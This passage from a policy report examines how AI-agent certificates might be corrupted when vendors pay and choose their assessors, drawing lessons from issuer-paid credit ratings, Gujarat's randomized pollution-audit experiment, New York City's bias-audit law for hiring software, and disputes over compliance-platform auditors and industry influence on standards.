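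The most promising change came in October, when the AICPA, the accountants' body that wrote the rules for SOC 2, announced a joint product with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is being piloted, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

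If licensed accountants carry out the audit, they will answer to state accountancy boards and to reviews by other firms, and not only to AIUC. That would largely answer the complaint that AIUC supervises its own auditors. But the AICPA now has a stake in the success of a product whose assessors it helps to oversee, though the state boards have no such stake. The accountants may also end up in the same position as the wholesaler's outside firm, which honestly ran a scoring program that the seller had written. An accountant who signs an opinion that relies on AIUC's attacks needs the power to add others, or to report that AIUC's were too easy. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA has objected to restrictive vendor contracts, and her objection should apply to the AICPA's own partner too.

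The joint product does not solve the problem of scope. A vendor could have its customer-service chatbot certified, put both logos on its home page and sell the wholesaler an invoice agent that nobody has tested. Insurance might help if a policy covers only the agent that AIUC certified, because the vendor would then have to have the invoice agent certified too in order to insure it. The purchasing manager could ask for the policy along with the certificate and check whether both name the invoice agent.

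## Credit ratings paid for by the rated company

A vendor pays for its own AIUC-1 certificate and chooses the auditor. Credit rating agencies have had a similar arrangement with the companies they rate for about fifty years. Researchers know far more about the agencies than about any AI certificate, because they can compare old ratings with what later happened to the bonds.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate the business. Their scales run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. The finer steps within the scales, such as the step from A− to A, are called notches. Debt in the BBB group or above is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk.

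### How issuers came to pay

In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most of the listed American railroad bonds. The ratings had no legal force, and Moody relied largely on public information. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) finds that when Moody rated a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher yield on it, so they evidently thought the ratings were informative.

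Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the issuer, the company that sells the bond. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. One explanation, mentioned in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that photocopying became cheap at about the same time, so subscribers could copy ratings for friends who hadn't paid. An issuer doesn't mind if people read its rating for free, since a good rating lowers its borrowing costs however many people see it.

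Regulators made ratings hard to avoid. The amount of capital that banks and insurers must hold depends on the ratings of the securities they own, and rules or contracts prevent many pension and money market funds from buying low-rated debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, designates the agencies whose ratings count for these purposes. A fund manager who thinks a bond's AAA rating is wrong may therefore still need that rating to buy the bond.

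A rating fee can be smaller than what the issuer saves from a better rating. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, so rating a $500 million bond would have cost at most $212,500. If a better rating cut the interest rate by ten basis points, the issuer would save $500,000 a year.

### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose the correct rating for a security is A. Three agencies assess it independently, and each is equally likely to rate it A−, A or A+, so each is right on average. The issuer gets a preliminary opinion from all three, then pays for the highest and publishes it. Investors see one rating from a respected agency and don't hear about the other two.

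The published rating is too high whenever at least one agency errs upwards, and the chance of that is

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

It is too low only if all three err downwards, which has a chance of 1/27. On average the published rating is 18/27, or two thirds, of a notch too high. The same calculation for other numbers of agencies gives this:

| Agencies consulted | Chance that the published rating is too high | Average inflation if errors are one notch | Average inflation if errors are two notches |
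|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 notches | 0.89 notches |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 notches | 1.33 notches |
| 5 | 87% | 0.86 notches | 1.73 notches |

This is a simplified version of the theory in Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. The last column shows why they blame complexity. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the issuer publishes every rating, because more information reassures investors and raises the price. Agencies disagree about a complicated security, and above some level of complexity the issuer profits by hiding the worse ratings. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, they use this to explain why issuers could pay for ratings for decades before the trouble became obvious. An issuer might even prefer a more complicated security because it offers a wider choice of ratings.

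Investors who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could mentally subtract two thirds of a notch from the rating, but a regulation that refers to AAA applies to the published rating without that adjustment.

It is harder to shop for favorable ratings on ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays, and can do so from public accounts. But an issuer of mortgage-backed securities can block an unwanted rating by withholding the information an agency needs.

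### What happened when S&P changed its customers

S&P began charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

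Jiang and colleagues estimate that ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The increase lowered the yield by roughly ten basis points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, but if it had only been correcting that, it would have had no reason to raise only these ratings. I therefore think the study is good evidence that payment affects ratings and that the effect on ordinary bonds was modest.

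### AAA ratings in the mortgage boom

The effect was far larger in collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO buys a pool of debts, often mortgage securities, and pays for it by selling notes in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be safe even if many of the debts go bad. The issuer wants as much of the CDO as possible to be rated AAA, because investors accept the lowest interest on those notes. The rating agency has to decide how large the top tranche can be.

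*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares how much of each of 916 CDOs a leading agency rated AAA with how much its model allowed. The agency often rated more AAA than the model allowed. It made the largest adjustments where the model allowed the least AAA, and the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the failure to meet the AAA standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection beneath it for a BBB rating.

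In an earlier version of the paper, from 2009, the adjustments were upward in 84% of cases and added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the share of the CDO rated AAA. In the fifth of the sample with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the model gave AAA to 42.6% of the average CDO, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. On a CDO of $500 million, that would turn $134 million of riskier notes into AAA notes. In the fifth with the largest AAA shares under the model, the adjustment was about zero.

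Adjusting a model's result by judgment is reasonable in principle, since a model leaves things out. Griffin and Tang checked whether an experienced manager or extra safeguards such as insurance could explain the adjustments, and found that they couldn't and that the model was a better guide than the adjusted results. CDO issuers could use the agencies' rating software for free, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating.

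The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to examine the causes of the 2008 crisis, used Moody's as its case study. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, as saying that Moody's gave an AAA rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone, more than 30 every working day. Agencies eventually downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities, according to commission work cited in Transcend's *The Last Mystery of the Financial Crisis*. A downgrade is only a change of opinion, and some of those securities may have paid in full, but AAA ratings are supposed to be the least likely to need changing.

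The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that "this crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies". It attributed the breakdown at Moody's to causes including pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, flawed computer models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and the lack of meaningful public oversight. Changing who paid would have dealt with the pressure from those firms and perhaps part of the pursuit of market share.

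### Does competition help?

The usual advice for a cosy market is to let in more competitors, and Fitch's growth made it possible to test this on credit ratings. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave between 1995 and 2006.

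They found that ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine when they compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its finances. Ratings also became less closely related to bonds' market yields and worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, where a ratio of one would mean ratings had no predictive value, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

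Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely reason. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from a damaged reputation, and a new rival reduces those profits. Ratings shopping is a poor explanation, because the study covers corporate bonds, which Moody's and S&P rate anyway.

But Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, and whatever attracted it to an industry might also have raised ratings there. For this reason, Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). Becker and Milbourn had tried to deal with the problem by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, and by checking that accounting figures still predicted defaults equally well where Fitch was strong. These precautions are sensible, but the study still isn't an experiment. I take the study as decent evidence that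 competition doesn't automatically improve ratings, and weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

Evidence on CDOs suggests that rating agencies also reacted to each other. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had only been shopping for the best rating, a second AAA should have meant fewer defaults. But each agency made upward adjustments when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A buyer who insists on two certificates may therefore get two that depend on each other.

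### The agencies' defence

The agencies' main argument is that a rater depends on its reputation. Executives at both Moody's and S&P said before the crisis that they valued it above revenue, and some research on the two companies, covering 1997 to 2002, supported them. But reputation disciplines agencies slowly, because defaults are rare and an agency may first rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures. It is also a weak check in a boom, when this year's fees may be worth more than all the business an agency could lose later. Moody's revenue from rating complex instruments grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007, according to Angelides's figures.

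The second argument is that the agencies made honest mistakes. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that practically nobody had foreseen the collapse, and that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P bending its standards for customers. The agencies' models did share mistakes, such as underestimating how many borrowers in different regions would default at the same time, and these can push every agency's ratings up without dishonesty. But a mistake in the model can't explain why an agency departed from its model in the issuer's favour, and did so most when the model's result was least welcome. According to Insurance Journal (2011), a Senate inquiry also published internal documents in which Moody's and S&P staff warned about the mortgage market, and the agencies failed to act. The lack of incriminating emails is weak evidence of honest error, since an analyst can give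 a customer the benefit of the doubt 84% of the time without writing down why.

Defenders also argue that the ratings were better than people remember. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) finds that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years. It concludes that charging issuers gives a clearer and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings.

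The ranking counts in the agencies' favour, but investors and regulators also relied on the level of risk each rating implied, and ratings can be in the right order while all being too high. A bank that has to hold only a little capital against AAA notes needs AAA to mean the same default risk on a CDO as on a corporate bond, but Skreta and Veldkamp note that complex CDOs defaulted significantly more often than corporate bonds with identical ratings.

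The agencies' best argument may be that investors wanted high ratings too. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* includes the complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. A fund manager may be looking for the highest-yielding bond the rules allow. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This doesn't excuse what happened with CDOs, but it means that charging the user doesn't fully solve the problem when the user also benefits from a generous rating. It may not be financially viable either, since Skreta and Veldkamp warn that ratings ordered by investors would remove the shopping bias but could collapse the market for information.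 Investors would again be tempted to wait for somebody else to pay.

### Repairs after 2008

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let issuers continue to pay for their ratings. It created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC, whose staff must examine every designated rating agency at least once a year and publish a summary of the findings. SEC (2012) describes an early round of these examinations. The act also required federal agencies to remove their reliance on ratings from their own rules. This change addresses the demand for AAA ratings as a way to satisfy regulations, which would persist whoever paid for the ratings.

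The SEC had already tried to curb ratings shopping with Rule 17g-5. An issuer that gives information about a mortgage security or similar product to the agency it hires must make the same information available to other designated agencies, which can then publish unsolicited ratings. The idea is clever because issuers can suppress a bad opinion by withholding information. Its weakness is that a rival agency has to do the work without pay and annoy a potential customer. The SEC's staff were still considering changes to the rule in 2012, so they evidently didn't think the problem was solved.

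Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a public body would have chosen which agency gave a structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid but could no longer have shopped around for an agency. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to study the idea and then introduce it unless it found that an alternative would serve the public better. In December 2012 the SEC's staff sent Congress a report that compared assignment with changes to Rule 17g-5 and with other ways of paying agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, the report recommended a roundtable. The SEC has not set up the assignment system.

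An agency that is assigned a share of the work regardless of quality has less incentive to do it well, unless the public body rewards accuracy. The Senate inquiry suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by how accurate their ratings turned out to be, which would have given them that incentive.

The effects of the reforms are hard to isolate because regulators in several countries tightened their rules at about the same time and investors had just learned from heavy losses. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, as had happened with corporate bonds, but stronger regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. That is somewhat encouraging, but government bonds differ from CDOs, and the study provides little evidence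 on whether any one reform worked. The market has barely changed, and at the end of 2025 the three big agencies still accounted for about 93% of outstanding ratings by designated agencies in the US.

### What carries over to AI certificates

Anyone who designs a certificate for AI agents can expect the same pressures. The vendor pays, the buyer can't easily check the result, and agents are complicated enough for competent assessors to disagree. Even with only one assessor, a vendor can shop for a good score by running a free scoring program on five configurations of its agent and advertising the best result, much as CDO issuers could try out the agencies' software. The openness that lets outsiders find errors in a tool like Microsoft's also lets vendors do this. A law requiring certificates would add buyers who need one only to comply and don't care about its contents.

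The most important difference between credit ratings and AI compliance tools is the evidence available for checking them. A missed bond payment is a public event, and thousands of bonds are rated on a common scale, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings with defaults and market prices. An AI agent has no equivalent of default, and the wholesaler may never notice that its invoice agent overpaid a supplier by 3%.

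Suppose that 2% of certified agents and 4% of uncertified ones have a serious failure each year, so the certificate halves the risk. A researcher would need to follow about 1,100 agents of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If only one failure in ten became known, the researcher would need nearly 12,000 of each. The agents would also have to stay roughly the same for that year, and somebody would have to collect the failures, including those that embarrass the vendors. Without such a record, a lenient certifier risks very little, because it doesn't face even the slow discipline that failed to restrain Moody's.

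An agent's certificate is easier to check than a bond's rating. A buyer who suspects that the certificate is too generous can right away give the agent 500 old invoices with known answers and count the mistakes, if the vendor allows it. Investors couldn't make a bond default early to test its rating, so they had to wait for a housing crash.

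## Audits paid for by the audited company: Gujarat and New York

An inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney again the following week, without waiting for a crisis as bond investors did. Four economists had this done in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, and compared this usual way of hiring auditors with a different one. Their experiment is probably the best evidence on how an audit changes when the audited company no longer controls the auditor's income.

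### The usual system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and the chimney. The firm sent its report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. To guard against cheating, the scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and limited them to 15 plants a year. A firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

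*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed before the experiment that the audit system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories that gave a figure had paid 24,000 on average, and some auditors charged as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and the industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up.

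### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. *Assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
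2. *Payment.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. *Repeat measurements.* Engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit plants in this category, so they weren't competing for the auditors' customers.
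4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the second year, an auditor who moved from the bottom group to the top one therefore earned 17,500 rupees more per audit. A factory that wanted a false report had to offer a bribe large enough to make up for the lost pay.

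### What the repeat measurements found

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If the factories had been aiming to pollute just under the limit, the colleges would have found a similar cluster.

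Combining the researchers' estimates for all eight air and water pollutants gives approximately this:

| | Within the limit, by the colleges' readings | Within the limit, by the auditors' readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

Under the old rules, 44 in 100 readings broke the limit, and the auditors falsely reported about 29 of those 44 as legal. Under the new rules, they reported about 5 in 38 such readings as legal.

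Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and new rules at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The difference therefore doesn't just reflect honest auditors being keener to join the new scheme. The auditors evidently already knew how to measure pollution accurately.

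About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank by nearly half, but they argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

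The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. Better audits probably reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

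### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee. Without repeat measurements, auditors could accept a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. These arguments are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

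The Gujarat experiment offers some weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules was falling gradually as they cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus began. Reports under the old rules stayed flat. Something else might have changed that January, but the bonus is the most likely cause. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after the colleges rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that the risk of a recheck has some effect by itself.

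There is no such evidence for the central pool, so the Gujarat experiment does not show that the audited company must never pay. It supports the package as a whole, which the researchers tentatively estimate cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

The policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) argued more bluntly that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than ones the factory hires. The blogger considered the old system a straw man and was surprised that anyone had allowed it, but still credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

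### What Gujarat and India adopted

According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator's leadership approved a reform in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to factories at random, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the match. The auditors get a predetermined fee, and academic experts recheck their work. But the factory pays the fee again, and neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions the bonus for accuracy among the reforms.

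By the researchers' reasoning, this version should keep much of the benefit, because a factory that can't choose the auditor or change the fee has no legitimate way to reward a lenient report. The factory could still offer a bribe, and without the bonus a smaller one would be enough. The statewide version doesn't seem to have had a comparable trial, so any claim that it works is an inference from the experiment.

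In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and bar auditors with family ties, financial interests or certain earlier work for the company. But the auditors' listed tasks include audits assigned by a project's own proponent, and it isn't obvious how that fits with random assignment. The rules give auditors the right to enter the premises and take samples when the government assigns the job, but not when the company does.

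The ministry left fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled fees and for regulators to repeat some audits. Repeating audits may be harder than pooling fees, because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, according to Mongabay-India.

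### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City chose an arrangement for hiring software close to the one gulzar05 called a straw man. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates or employees up for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law was the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products, and enforcement began in July 2023.

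New York City's Local Law 144 defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) adds that the auditor must be able to exercise objective and impartial judgment. It excludes anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone with a job at, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and the city doesn't license auditors. One member of the public raised this in a comment on the draft rule, which is posted on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), and argued that the city should regulate the auditors too.

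The city did write the calculation itself. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people the tool selected by the number it assessed, which gives the selection rate. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a tool assesses 3,000 applicants, and 600 of them didn't state their sex or race:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
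|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 700 | 189 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 500 | 90 | 18% | 0.60 |

The ratio for Black women is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60. If the auditor compared only women with men, the ratio would be 0.82 and the problem would be easy to miss. The city's rule requires ratios for sex and race combined as well as separately, so the auditor can't leave out the 0.60. A public author has this advantage over a vendor that picks its own comparison.

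The rule still has gaps. The auditor only has to report the number of people whose group is unknown, here a fifth of the total, and leaves them out of the ratios. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would also miss the European hiring agent's rejection of older women. The city sets no pass mark. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer that publishes 0.60 has met its duty under Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

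### The employer decides whether the law applies

An employer needs an audit only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. According to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, the city considers a tool to do this only if its output is the only or most important factor in the decision, or if the employer uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's.

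In practice, the company judges for itself whether it meets one of these tests. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a manager reads the top 50 and interviews ten, the employer can say that the manager's opinion mattered most, although the software removed 950 people the manager never saw. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, confirms that companies fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. It also describes state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and vendors.

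Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers in the law's first months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit, since the employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer that gets a bad ratio can also stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law applies to it, much as a bond issuer could leave an unwelcome rating unpublished.

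Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. This shows how little the public can learn from the law, but it doesn't measure lawbreaking, because many of the other 98% may have no tool that the law covers.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff found 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the city's own review had found one. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when an employer had disclosed nothing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals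 increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

The law allows penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used a tool for a year without an audit could therefore owe more than $500,000, which is enough on paper to deter violations. But in the comptroller's sample, the city caught at most one case in 17, and only among companies it had chosen to look at.

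The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the enforcement gaps among the developments that employers should know about. It also listed a new Illinois law that, since January 2026, has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses. A law that combined this ban with New York's requirement to measure disparity would be stronger than either, because Illinois doesn't require the measurement and New York doesn't forbid any particular result.

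### The allegations against Delve

The accusations against Delve, a compliance-software company, concern auditors whom the company helps to select. They remain allegations, and Delve disputes them. *Delve*, by the anonymous accuser deepdelver, alleges that evidence was fabricated, that the company effectively did the auditors' job itself, and that the auditors were certification mills operating through American shell companies.

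Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* also rejects this. It says customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network, which the company describes as independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. These moves show a loss of confidence, but they aren't evidence that the allegations are true.

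By Delve's own account, auditors review the evidence on its dashboard and the customer gets a draft report to edit, all before the auditors independently test the controls. This could be innocent, because a SOC 2 report includes a long description of the customer's systems, which the customer normally supplies. It would be serious if the draft already contained the test results, as the accuser alleges.

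The method from Gujarat could settle this, though comparing the wording of reports can't. Someone with no stake in the outcome would pick a fifth of the reports at random, have a second accounting firm repeat the tests, and compare the results. Until somebody does, the customers carry much of the risk. IANS Research warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

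### Choice, payment and rechecks compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | Rarely anybody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A central pool, at a fixed price | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Chance | The factory, at a fixed price | Academic experts |
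| New York | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| SOC 2 through Delve, by its own account | The customer, with or without Delve's network | Presumably the customer | Nobody as a matter of routine, though other accountants review the firm |

New York's arrangement looks most like Gujarat's old one, but it is weaker in some ways because Gujarat certified its auditors and made them rotate. Nobody has repeated enough of the New York auditors' calculations to know whether they falsify their ratios. Gujarat's auditors might also have kept a respectable reputation, at least on paper, if the colleges had never rechecked the chimneys.

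A public authority wrote the test in both places, so neither case had the problem of a vendor designing its own scoring program. Gujarat's old audits still failed badly, because the factories controlled who applied the test and hardly anyone repeated it. In New York, employers control both who applies the test and whether anyone does. Randomly assigning auditors would not affect an employer that has decided it doesn't need one.

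For the audits that do take place, rechecking should be cheaper in New York than in Gujarat. In Gujarat, a college had to send people with sampling equipment to a textile mill. In New York, a second auditor could recalculate the 0.60 from the same applicant file in an afternoon, and could also check whether the file left anyone out if the city could obtain the employer's original records.

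## How companies shape the standards for AI agents

Public authorities wrote the tests for Gujarat's chimneys and New York's hiring software. In the United States and Europe they are also working on standards for AI agents, but companies that sell agents, or the software to control them, supply much of the text and many of the people who draft it. This may be a sensible use of expertise, but it may also let the industry write the tests used to judge it.

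### When influence becomes capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want, because they have enough at stake to fight for it. Suppose a rule about agents' logs costs ten million customers $4 each and brings four vendors $5 million each. Customers lose twice as much in total as the vendors gain, but the vendors are more likely to shape the rule, because each has enough at stake to pay a lawyer to follow every draft, while no customer will spend an afternoon to save $4.

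Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private standard-setters, including ISO and IEC, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They found that to win there, companies needed money and technical skill, but also had to hear about proposals while drafters could still change them and have a national organisation that could present their views effectively. European firms often did better than American ones for this reason.

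A rule can favor industry without being a case of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that the rule moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry wanted this move and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Without such a test, the accusation is too easy to make. Both the wholesaler and its vendor would benefit from a common format for agents' logs, so the vendor's support for one doesn't prove capture.

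Capture can also happen without bribes or bad faith, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, which is a fair point against one version of capture theory. But companies can also gain from weak rules or no rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the concern that AI changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise get it from those companies.

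Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how industry influences American AI policy. In 15 of 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers consider. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. These interviews are a useful guide to where to look for industry influence, but they record experts' concerns and aren't evidence that companies changed any particular rule.

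The same caution applies to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, in which Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape the public debate and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The researchers treat the problem as an emergency. By Carpenter and Moss's test, though, promoting the slogan "regulation stifles innovation" shows a company's intent, but proving capture also requires finding a rule that changed as a result.

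### Who answered NIST

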